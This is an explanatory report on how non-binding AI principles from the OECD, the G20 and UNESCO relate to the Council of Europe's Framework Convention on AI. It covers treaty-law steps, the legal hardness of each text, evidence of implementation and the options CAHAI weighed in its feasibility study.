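# From the OECD AI Principles to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

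## What separates a recommendation from a binding treaty?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe agreement whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Countries that join it promise to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, adopted the text in May 2024 after negotiations that included the European Union and eleven non-member states, among them the United States and Japan.

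Before the Framework Convention, governments had agreed on AI texts that are not legally binding. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy economies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. A month later the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from them, and in 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation.

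As of October 2026 the Convention does not bind anyone either. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories, one ratification (the European Union's) and no date of entry into force. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed, but their signatures do not oblige them to carry out the treaty's provisions. A reader needs a little treaty law to understand why, and to judge whether the principles of 2019 led to the treaty or whether promises about the most powerful AI systems could also lead to one.

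### Soft law and treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making and interpreting treaties, defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The Council of Europe repeats this wording in its glossary of treaty terms. International organisations can also make treaties. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, and the glossary counts conventions, agreements, charters, codes and framework conventions as treaties.

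Soft law covers written commitments between states that are not legally binding, such as recommendations and declarations. Whether a text is binding depends on what the states that agreed to it intended. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) notes that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the states indicate otherwise. Governments that do not want a binding agreement therefore take care to say so. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and co-operation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. A 1992 statement on managing forests has the words "Non-Legally Binding" in its title.

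The difference shows when a state breaks its commitments. A state must perform a treaty in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts with it, and a state injured by a breach can make a legal claim, use any dispute procedure both sides have accepted, and ask for reparation. Under soft law, such as a recommendation, the injured state can complain, argue that the other should have behaved better, and apply political pressure.

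It is unclear how much the difference between a recommendation and a binding treaty matters in practice. Abbott and colleagues leave the question open, at least for treaties with no outside body to apply them. Their only reason for thinking it matters is indirect: states choose between the two forms with great care, so they must believe the choice has consequences. That care is decent evidence of what governments believe, but weaker evidence of what treaties do. Abbott and colleagues also note that soft law can harden, because a non-binding declaration may still change what states do and what they expect of each other, until a custom or a treaty grows out of it. Something like that may have happened with AI between 2019 and 2024, but the fact that the OECD principles came before the convention does not settle whether it did.

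### From an adopted text to a treaty in force

A treaty comes to bind its members in steps, and press coverage often runs them together.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. In the Council of Europe, treaties are adopted by the Committee of Ministers, where each member state has one representative. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit, which with 46 members means at least 24 votes. A second decision, by the same majorities, opens the treaty for signature. The Convention was adopted in Strasbourg and opened for signature in Vilnius a little under four months later.

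By signing a treaty, a state signals that it intends to join. Signing does not bind the state to the treaty's provisions, but it does create a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article, as quoted in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*, obliges a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, provided this is not unduly delayed.

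This duty is thin because it requires a state only to refrain from certain acts. A government that signed the Convention in 2024 and has since passed no law and set up no oversight body has not breached Article 18. The Convention's purpose of keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law is also so broad that it is hard to name an act, short of a flagrant one, that would plainly defeat it. The duty does apply widely, though. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a page in a database of international agreements, describes the 1969 rules as largely a codification of customary law, which arguably makes them binding even on states that never joined the 1969 convention. Treaties between states and international organisations have a separate Vienna convention, from 1986, which matters here because the European Union is an organisation, not a state.

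Ratification is a signatory's definitive consent to be bound by a treaty. In many countries parliament must approve it first, and years can pass between a minister's signature and the deposit of the ratification papers. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, for constitutional reasons. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another United Nations agency, explains that these have the same legal effect. Accession also has that effect, and is the usual route for a state that neither took part in the negotiations nor signed.

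A treaty binds those that have ratified it once it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own threshold for this. Article 30 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, which starts when the threshold is met. If the ratification that met the threshold arrived on 10 March, the three months would end on 10 June and the Convention would enter into force on 1 July. A signatory that ratified later would have its own waiting period of the same length. Article 30 names the European Union separately from the member states, so the Union's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three.

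A state or organisation becomes a party to a treaty only when it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. The Council of Europe lists the European Union under "Parties" on its web page about the Convention, although by its own glossary's definition the Convention has no parties yet.

### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves each party wide discretion over how to carry them out. It is as binding as any other treaty, and the discretion lies in what it asks for. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the Convention, a party may meet its obligations by adopting new measures or by keeping ones it already has, and administrative measures or non-binding guidance may be among them. (The explanatory report is a commentary on the articles. It helps a reader to understand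 them, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.)

Negotiators often choose this form so that they can leave details for later, usually to a protocol. A protocol is a further treaty that complements, amends or modifies an earlier one. The protocols that matter most here add duties, which do not automatically bind states that accepted the parent treaty. SPREP (2025), an environmental organisation of Pacific island states, describes an optional protocol as independent and open to separate ratification, so that some parties can go further among themselves than all of them would agree to go together. The Convention leaves room for such additions. Its preamble refers to its "framework character" and says that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

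The standard example of a general treaty leading to precise rules is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed a convention in Vienna (a different Vienna Convention from the one on treaty law) that bound them to protect the ozone layer, mostly in general terms. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, with precise and elaborate rules on the substances that destroy ozone. Anyone who hopes that a vague AI treaty will lead to stricter rules has this sequence in mind. But Abbott and colleagues also describe cases where the law did not harden. The international rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legal hardness for decades, and the rules on exchange rates became softer.

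### Three scales of hardness

The labels "binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse for comparing texts. Abbott and colleagues instead grade a commitment on three scales.

- **Obligation** is whether the commitment legally binds, and how unconditionally.
- **Precision** is how exactly the text defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how much authority the states have handed to an outside body, such as a court, to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules.

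An agreement can rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 ozone convention was binding, but much of it was so general that it amounted to encouragement, and no independent body backed it. The Helsinki Final Act had no legal force, but a government could have known better what was expected of it under the Act than under the ozone convention. Abbott and colleagues call the Act moderately precise and rate its precision as high in a table with only two grades.

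Abbott and colleagues also use "soft" more broadly than many lawyers do, applying it to binding treaties that are low in precision or delegation. The narrower sense, in which soft law means only non-binding commitments, is easier to work with because it separates whether a text is binding from how demanding it is.

A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. "Drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles an hour if drivers would have done 50 anyway and take "slowly" to mean 40. Between states, vagueness becomes a problem when it is combined with low delegation. Courts inside a country can turn a phrase like "due care" into a workable rule, case by case. Between states there is often no such court, so each government ends up interpreting the vague phrase that was supposed to constrain it.

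The Convention has this difficulty. Article 12 says that each party "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems. The word "shall" creates a duty, but "as appropriate" lets each party decide much of what that duty involves. If two parties disagree over what the article requires, Article 29 provides for negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, but not for a compulsory court. Once in force, the Convention would therefore score high on obligation and low on the other two scales, close to the ozone convention in 1985.

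### The organisations and the timeline

Four organisations produced the texts in this history, and they differ in what they can do.

The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries, mostly wealthy market economies, that compares national policies and issues standards for them. A number of non-member countries have also signed up to its AI principles.

The G20 is a forum for the leaders of nineteen large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and it works through declarations.

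Nearly every country in the world, including China, belongs to UNESCO, so its recommendations have by far the widest formal backing of the texts discussed here.

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its 46 members include all European Union states and countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.

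The Council of Europe and the European Union are separate organisations. The EU has 27 member states and passes laws that apply directly in them, including its 2024 AI Act. The Council of Europe drafts treaties that each state can choose whether to join. The EU signed and ratified the Convention as a body outside the Council with its own legal standing, and its ratification is counted separately from those of its member states.

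Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Governments and companies have made promises about severe risks from frontier systems, such as their misuse to build weapons or a loss of human control over them. The Convention has no separate category for frontier AI. Its definition of an AI system covers both a model that scores loan applicants and the newest general-purpose system.

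The dates below come from the explanatory report, the treaty record at Overheid.nl and, for the G20, a timeline by the OECD.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD adopts its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Principles) | Soft law |
| June 2019 | G20 leaders endorse AI principles drawn from the OECD's | Soft law |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Soft law |
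| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe adopts the Convention | Text final; binds nobody |
| 5 September 2024 | Convention opens for signature in Vilnius | Signatories take on the Article 18 duty only |
| 15 May 2026 | European Union ratifies | First of the five ratifications needed; not in force |

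## What did the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO ask of governments?

The OECD's text came first and took about a year to write. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, AIGO, to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. AIGO had over 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee developed a draft from the group's final paper and approved it in mid-March, and the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. That was fast for a text backed by dozens of governments, and it probably helped that the text was non-binding and so needed no ratification.

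The OECD's list of AIGO members gives an idea of whose views went into the principles. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, led the group. Most members belonged to government delegations, which included officials from the US State and Commerce Departments and the European Commission. The business delegation included people from Microsoft and IBM, and trade unions had their own delegation. The AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI each had an invited expert in the group, as did UNESCO, whose expert was an assistant director-general. Russia sent a ministry official and a researcher. The list included nobody from China, India, Saudi Arabia or the Council of Europe.

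### The OECD Recommendation

Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD AI Principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a copy of the OECD's press release, lists them as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They included the United States but not China. Agence Europe noted that some European Union states, such as Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, were also missing.

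The OECD calls these countries adherents, meaning any country, OECD member or not, that has formally joined the Recommendation. An adherent makes a political commitment to the principles, and the other adherents can expect it to do its best to implement them, but it takes on no legal duty. The OECD's Council can also adopt a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, but for AI it used a non-binding Recommendation. The press release that AIhub copied defends this choice on the grounds that the OECD's privacy guidelines were never legally binding either, yet they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

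The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle, from design to retirement. Governments are involved indirectly, because those that adhere to the Recommendation should promote and implement these principles. The table lists the principles as they stood in 2019.

| Principle | What AI actors should do |
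|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue AI that benefits people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as room for a human to decide |
| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, help them understand its outcome, and enable those it harms to challenge that outcome |
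| Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, keep decisions traceable, and manage risk at every stage |
| Accountability | Answer for the system's proper functioning and for the other four principles |

The second half concerns governments directly. It recommends that they:

- invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment in it;
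- build up the data, computing power and networks that AI depends on;
- shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use;
- train people to work with AI and support workers whose jobs it displaces;
- co-operate across borders, including on technical standards.

Much of the OECD's advice to governments is about promoting AI. Governments should review their regulation, but the stated purpose of the review is "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". None of the five recommendations tells a government to prohibit a use of AI or to pass a law. Some of the wording is also loose. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, so a government that considered it and decided against it would still have followed the recommendation.

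The Recommendation therefore ranks low on obligation. Its precision is mixed, because the definitions are fairly exact but the expected conduct is not. Most of the principles carry a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context", and the OECD leaves others to decide what is appropriate. The Recommendation also ranks low on delegation. The Council instructed its digital policy committee to monitor implementation and report back after five years. The committee can collect information and write guidance, but it cannot rule that a country has fallen short. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal guide to AI rules in different jurisdictions, notes that the Recommendation does not explicitly govern compliance or regulatory oversight, and that whether companies have to follow the principles depends on how each state implements them.

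The number of adherents has grown slowly, reaching 46 by December 2023. Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members in the meantime, but the only new adherents were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview of the principles gave the total as 47 in January 2026. That figure may be one short, because Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes the country as one of ten non-members to have joined, which together with 38 members would make 48.

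One practical consequence of adhering to the Recommendation is that a country becomes eligible to seek membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that runs joint research and pilot projects. GPAI was launched in 2020 on the initiative of Canada and France and joined forces with the OECD in 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere before it can join, and must also show that it promotes responsible AI and pay €20,000 a year. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and, by the OECD's own timeline, entered GPAI in February 2026. It may have had other reasons to adhere, but the sequence shows how a membership condition can give governments a reason to adhere to a non-binding text.

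### What counts as an AI system

The most widely copied part of the Recommendation is probably its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, to pursue objectives that humans have defined. By 2023 that definition fitted some of the best-known systems badly. The Council adopted a revised definition on 8 November 2023, and the OECD's *What is AI?* explains the edits.

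The largest change is that the new text drops "human-defined" and covers "explicit or implicit objectives". A chess program has an explicit objective, because a programmer wrote it in. A self-driving system may have the rule "if the light is red, stop" but no code that mentions avoiding accidents, so that objective is implicit in its rules. The objectives of large language models are harder still to identify, because developers train them to imitate human writing and may not know which objectives are implicit in the training data. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that such a system fell outside the definition because nobody had defined its objectives. The OECD still holds that the development of every AI system began with a human.

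The revision also says that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. In ordinary technical use, inference is what a finished model does when given a question, but the OECD also uses the word for the building phase, when a machine-learning system derives a model from data. A smaller edit added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition includes systems that produce text, images or video.

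Under the new definition, AI systems also differ in adaptiveness, meaning how much they change after deployment. A speech recogniser, for example, adjusts to one person's voice. This complicates regulation because later adaptation may invalidate a safety check done at launch. Assurance about an adaptive system therefore has to cover every future version, which the OECD calls considerably more difficult than checking a system that stays the same.

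The OECD's definition does not draw a sharp line between AI and other software. The OECD concedes that there is a continuum, and that the public no longer thinks of some techniques, such as software that reads printed text, as AI. The definition covers simple systems as well as complex ones, and it deliberately leaves open who is liable when something goes wrong. Much of its appeal is that it leaves each government to write its own rules, so governments that disagree about regulation can still share a definition. The OECD (2024) noted in a report to its Council that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Convention both took up the revised definition.

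The OECD also adapted its text to the work of other bodies, which by 2023 were drafting their own texts and adapting them to the OECD's. One edit that year replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, which the OECD said was for clarity and alignment with other international processes.

### The 2024 revision

The 2019 text required a five-year review. The resulting report to the Council found the Recommendation still fit for purpose overall but proposed amendments, and ministers adopted a revised version on 3 May 2024. Most of the amendments respond to generative AI, which policymakers had hardly discussed in 2019.

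The second principle now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. AI actors should also have safeguards against deliberate or accidental misuse and against uses that the designers did not intend. The risks they should manage now expressly include infringements of intellectual property and labour rights. The OECD changed "bias" to "harmful bias" to target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination. It also added an explicit mention of environmental sustainability. It moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, on the grounds that they apply to all five principles.

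One addition bears directly on the most capable systems. It calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD's review traces this addition to discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, and it names the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. So an idea from the debate on severe AI risk took about six months to enter an intergovernmental standard with more than 40 adherents. The wording is soft even by OECD standards, because the mechanisms should exist only "as appropriate" and the sentence does not specify who should build them, who decides that behaviour is undesired, or how quickly anyone must act.

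The 2024 revision made the Recommendation longer and more current but not uniformly stricter, as the transparency principle shows. Under the 2019 text, AI actors should give people plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision so that those it harmed could challenge it. The 2024 text extends this to the sources of the data, which is an advance, but adds that AI actors should provide the plain information "where feasible and useful". People who suffer harm should still get information that lets them challenge an output, but the text no longer specifies that this information must be plain or must cover the system's logic.

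The next review is due by May 2029, five years after the revision. After that, the committee only has to report every ten years, which is a long interval for a text that was revised twice in its first five years.

### What the G20 took over

In June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and annexed a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. The annex reproduces both halves of the OECD text, the five principles for AI actors and the five recommendations to governments. The ministers supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that they exist without agreeing to them.

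The ministers thus supported the half that described how developers and operators of AI should behave, but did not give the same support to the half about their own conduct. At the Osaka summit later that month, the G20's leaders welcomed the principles and called them non-binding. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation says the leaders "welcomed" the principles, while its 2024 review says they "endorsed" them. The first is closer to what happened.

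The G20 statement extended the principles to six countries that were not among the OECD's 42 signatories: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China mattered most because it was the main rival of the United States in AI research and industry and had played no part in AIGO. Neither had India or Saudi Arabia, while Russia had helped draft the principles but had not signed them. All six now accepted a common vocabulary of transparency, safety and accountability, and a line saying that AI actors should respect human rights and democratic values.

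That line means little, because a government that does not hold competitive elections can easily support "democratic values" in a non-binding annex when nobody will ask it to show compliance. The annex set no deadline and required no report, and it ranks at or near the bottom of the texts in this history on all three scales. It shows that nearly every major economy found the wording acceptable, but it does not show that these states would accept the same wording in a treaty.

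Saudi Arabia later joined the OECD Recommendation itself. India, China and Russia were not among its adherents at the end of 2023, although India is a member of GPAI.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO started later and sought agreement among more countries. Its General Conference, the assembly of all member states, decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In 2020 the director-general appointed 24 experts, who wrote a first draft that UNESCO put out for consultation. Government representatives negotiated the text in 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November of that year. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, more than four times the number of OECD adherents.

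UNESCO's Recommendation is much longer than the OECD text. It sets out values and principles, then covers eleven areas of policy, from data and education to health and culture. The OECD mostly describes good qualities that an AI system should have, while UNESCO also names some things that nobody should do with one. AI systems should not be used "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The Recommendation also says that governments should not give AI systems legal personality and that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to them.

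The environment and gender each have their own policy area. Governments and companies should assess an AI system's environmental impact over its whole life, including its carbon footprint, energy use and the raw materials used in its hardware. Governments should also set aside public money for schemes that support women and girls in the field, and act against stereotypes that AI systems reproduce. The 2019 OECD text includes gender as one item in a list of inequalities and mentions protecting nature.

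UNESCO's ban on social scoring and mass surveillance is the closest any of the three texts comes to a rule that a government could break. But UNESCO does not define where ordinary policing ends and mass surveillance begins, so each government can decide that its own programme is permitted. China accepted the text along with everyone else. The UNESCO Recommendation is therefore somewhat more precise than the OECD's in these passages and about as precise elsewhere.

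On obligation, the text's recommendations are not binding, but UNESCO's constitution is a treaty. It requires member states to submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. A government can ignore the advice on social scoring without breaking international law, but it neglects a treaty duty if it never sends a report. No UNESCO body can punish a government for either, so delegation stays low.

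The United States, which has the largest AI companies, neither negotiated nor adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, the most widely backed text on AI ethics. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, before the drafting began. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's near-universal membership is therefore less valuable for any rule that depends on American firms. By contrast, the United States took part in AIGO and joined the OECD Recommendation on the first day.

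After the Recommendation's adoption, UNESCO released two voluntary tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a questionnaire about a country's laws, social and cultural conditions, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure, and it leads to a country report with suggestions. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI system. Public bodies that plan to buy or build one can use it to work out who it might harm, and how, before they go ahead. Both tools address a common complaint about texts of this kind, which is that officials agree with them but don't know how to put them into practice.

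### Did anything change?

The fullest evidence on the OECD text is the 2024 report to the Council, in which the OECD assesses its own standard. The report's main source is a database of AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites contact points in 70 jurisdictions to fill in a structured survey on what their governments have done. A 2023 OECD stocktake drew on the same database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, including 850 reported by the 46 adherents and the European Union. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

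These numbers show that governments became active on AI, but not that the Recommendation caused this activity. The OECD counts an initiative as implementation if its content matches a principle, whatever its origin. One of its examples under transparency is a French law on government algorithms from 2016, three years before the principle existed. Others are laws on self-driving cars and, under digital infrastructure, AI measures in response to COVID-19. The report finds that "evidence indicates progress" for each of the ten principles, but its method had no baseline or comparison group and was very unlikely to produce any other finding.

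The OECD's own figures allow a rough comparison. Adherents and the European Union reported about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions in the database reported 170 in total, or about seven each. The gap may not be an effect of adherence. Adherents are on average much richer, have more AI industry to make policy about, and have a closer relationship with the OECD, which runs the survey. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

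Countries that had not adhered to the OECD principles also wrote AI strategies. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, list thirteen African countries that had introduced strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Only one of them, Egypt, was an adherent in December 2023. The African Union adopted its own strategy in 2024, with risk categories that the OECD text does not use, such as risks to African values. Okolo and Raji also describe a Nigerian bill that lists ethical principles like the OECD's but omits sustainability and inclusive growth. Their broader criticism is that the OECD principles are gaining momentum without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. This criticism concerns fairness and fit rather than what the principles achieved, but the African strategies do weaken the inference that a country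 with a national AI strategy followed the OECD.

Better evidence comes from cases where a government named its source. The OECD reports that Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in their national strategies, that Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector, and that the United Kingdom's and Israel's cross-sector principles reflect them. In its guide to managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. The definition of an AI system is the strongest case because readers can compare the wording directly. In most of these cases, one official document influenced another.

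The report also contains the results of a questionnaire that the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023. The chart of what adherents see as the main opportunities of generative AI is based on seventeen replies, and the chart of the main risks on seven. The text beside the second chart says that "most Adherents" regard disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, but seven replies are too few to support that claim about 46 adherents.

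The written answers are more informative, partly because they are less favourable. Governments said the principles helped them shape national policy and align it with other countries' policies. Some also said they struggled to turn such high-level values into practical measures, and that they lacked money or technical knowledge. Several thought the principles would not be enough without regulation. One wanted more research on whether the principles work at all, particularly against risks from frontier systems.

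Adopted policies also differ widely in weight. Under the principle on human rights, the OECD found that governments had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines". The report lists Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act under several principles, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The report also cites the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the president revoked that same month. A database of initiatives shows that governments announced these measures, but not what companies or public agencies do differently.

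A few entries come closer to describing what governments do. The OECD reports that Dutch public authorities must now assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use an algorithm, and that Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms their city governments use. Outsiders can check whether these things are done. The OECD does not report how often a Dutch assessment led an authority to change or abandon a system, so it is hard to know whether the requirement changed decisions or only added paperwork. The OECD also describes national mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating AI strategies as "still rare", so in most countries nobody is collecting such figures.

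UNESCO's readiness assessments have a similar limit. They measure how prepared a country is to follow the Recommendation, so even a long list of completed assessments would not show whether the Recommendation had led any government to stop a surveillance programme. Completing one does involve more than signing a declaration, because the government goes through a questionnaire and accepts a published report about itself, which may give local critics something to quote. Saudi Arabia completed an assessment, which UNESCO published in December 2024, and the Saudi Gazette presents it as a mark of the kingdom's standing in AI governance.

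## Why did the Council of Europe choose to write a treaty?

The Council of Europe began to consider a legal framework for AI five days before the OECD adopted its principles. On 17 May 2019 the foreign ministers of its member states, meeting in Helsinki as the Committee of Ministers, told their deputies, the diplomats who do the Committee's everyday work, to examine whether such a framework was feasible and what it might contain. The ministers' decision, in the Council of Europe's *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), is dated 17 May, although Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, dates the Committee's move to July 2019.

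The Council of Europe began work on a legal framework alongside the principles, though it is easy to see the treaty as a second stage that followed them. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a British peer, described roughly that sequence in his foreword to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer by Leslie, Burr and colleagues from the Alan Turing Institute in London. He wrote that countries signed up to ethical principles in 2019 and that in 2020 the AI community began to work out how to apply them. The ministers in Helsinki may have known what the OECD was about to adopt, since its draft had been ready since March, but they could not have known how well the principles would work.

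The ministers had not yet chosen a treaty. Their decision provided for recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors, and other instruments only "if required". The Council of Europe also had its own soft law on AI. Its *Feasibility Study* (2020) lists several texts, including an ethical charter for AI in the courts (December 2018), guidelines on AI and data protection (January 2019) and a declaration on manipulation by algorithms (February 2019). If soft law helped lead to the Convention, these texts may have contributed as much as the OECD's.

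### Two earlier treaties on technology

The Council of Europe had already written treaties in response to new technology, and two of them had attracted countries from outside Europe.

The OECD adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on the same problem, Convention 108, for signature in January 1981. The convention protects people when organisations process their personal data by computer. Among other things, it gives them a right to know that this is happening and why. Four decades later, the OECD again chose a non-binding text for AI and the Council of Europe again chose a treaty, which suggests that the difference owes a good deal to what each organisation usually does.

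The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime followed in 2001. It requires its parties to criminalise certain acts committed against or by means of computers, give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence, and help each other with cases. By the end of 2020 it had 64 parties. The Council of Europe, which still included Russia, had 47 members then, so at least 17 of the parties were non-members, among them the United States and Japan. Convention 108 had 55 parties, eight of them non-members. A non-member can usually join such a treaty if the Committee of Ministers invites it and the existing parties agree unanimously. A regional organisation can therefore use a treaty to write rules for countries that do not belong to it.

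The Council of Europe's study presents Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as successes, and by number of parties they are. But they are a favourable sample, since the study elsewhere mentions a 1977 Council of Europe convention on product liability that was still not in force. The two successful treaties are also not framework conventions. The Budapest Convention requires governments to criminalise specific acts, so its record is weak evidence for what a much looser treaty on AI could achieve.

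### What CAHAI found

On 11 September 2019 the ministers' deputies approved the terms of reference of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which gave the committee until the end of 2021 to study a legal framework. It first met that November in Strasbourg. According to Hoxtell, only the member states could take decisions. Observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could speak, submit papers and join working groups, as could companies, academics and civil society organisations. The OECD and United Nations bodies also took part, so the people working on the treaty knew about the work on non-binding instruments.

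CAHAI commissioned Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena to survey existing ethical guidelines. They reviewed 116 documents, most of them from Europe, North America and Asia, and found that the guidelines shared general principles but often differed sharply in their practical advice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether a developer should achieve it by publishing source code, by opening the training data to auditors or in some other way. Only a little over half of the documents mentioned human rights.

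This survey is one of the clearer links between soft law and the treaty. CAHAI drew on it when proposing principles for a legal framework, such as human dignity and the prevention of harm. The guidelines therefore supplied some of the material for a binding text, even though CAHAI thought they were not enough alone.

CAHAI also asked governments what they had done. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had laws on specific uses, such as the testing of self-driving cars. General human rights law still applied, and CAHAI accepted that there was no legal vacuum, but it found gaps. Discrimination law, for example, protects people against unequal treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnicity. An AI system may sort customers into new groups that match none of those grounds and always charge one group more, which could be unfair without being illegal. Data protection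 law covers only personal data, but an AI system can do harm with data that identify nobody. People can go to court when their own rights have been violated, but it is much harder to bring a case about damage to an election or to democratic institutions.

CAHAI gave several reasons why non-binding texts could not fill these gaps. The interests of companies that sell AI systems can conflict with those of the people the systems may harm, so companies may use self-regulation to avoid binding rules. Voluntary codes also lack effective enforcement and depend entirely on their signatories' goodwill. CAHAI added that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges every Council of Europe member to protect people's rights effectively, and that a government cannot meet that duty by leaving companies to regulate themselves. It did see soft law, which governments can adopt and amend quickly, as a useful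 supplement to binding rules.

These arguments are reasonable, but CAHAI had little evidence about outcomes. Ienca and Vayena compared what guidelines recommended, and CAHAI did not report how often companies or public bodies followed them. The objection about goodwill also applies partly to treaties because, as CAHAI acknowledged, nobody can make a state ratify one.

### The options

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. The table gives the main options it compared, with the arguments on each side.

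| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights | Would affirm rights relating to AI in the strongest form, without waiting for a suitable case to reach the Court | Unsuited to detailed requirements; binds only states that ratify it; the Court already has too many cases |
| Update Convention 108 or the Budapest Convention | Could use existing networks, such as national data protection authorities | Each covers only part of the problem, and amendment is slow |
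| Write a new convention with specific rights and duties | Would give people and companies legal protection, and states common rules | Might be premature, put states off or hold back innovation |
| Write a framework convention | Would make broad principles binding and leave detail to national law or later protocols | People could not rely on the rights in it until their own state had legislated; protocols could complicate compliance |
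| Adopt a recommendation, declaration or guide | Quick to adopt and easy to revise | No enforcement |

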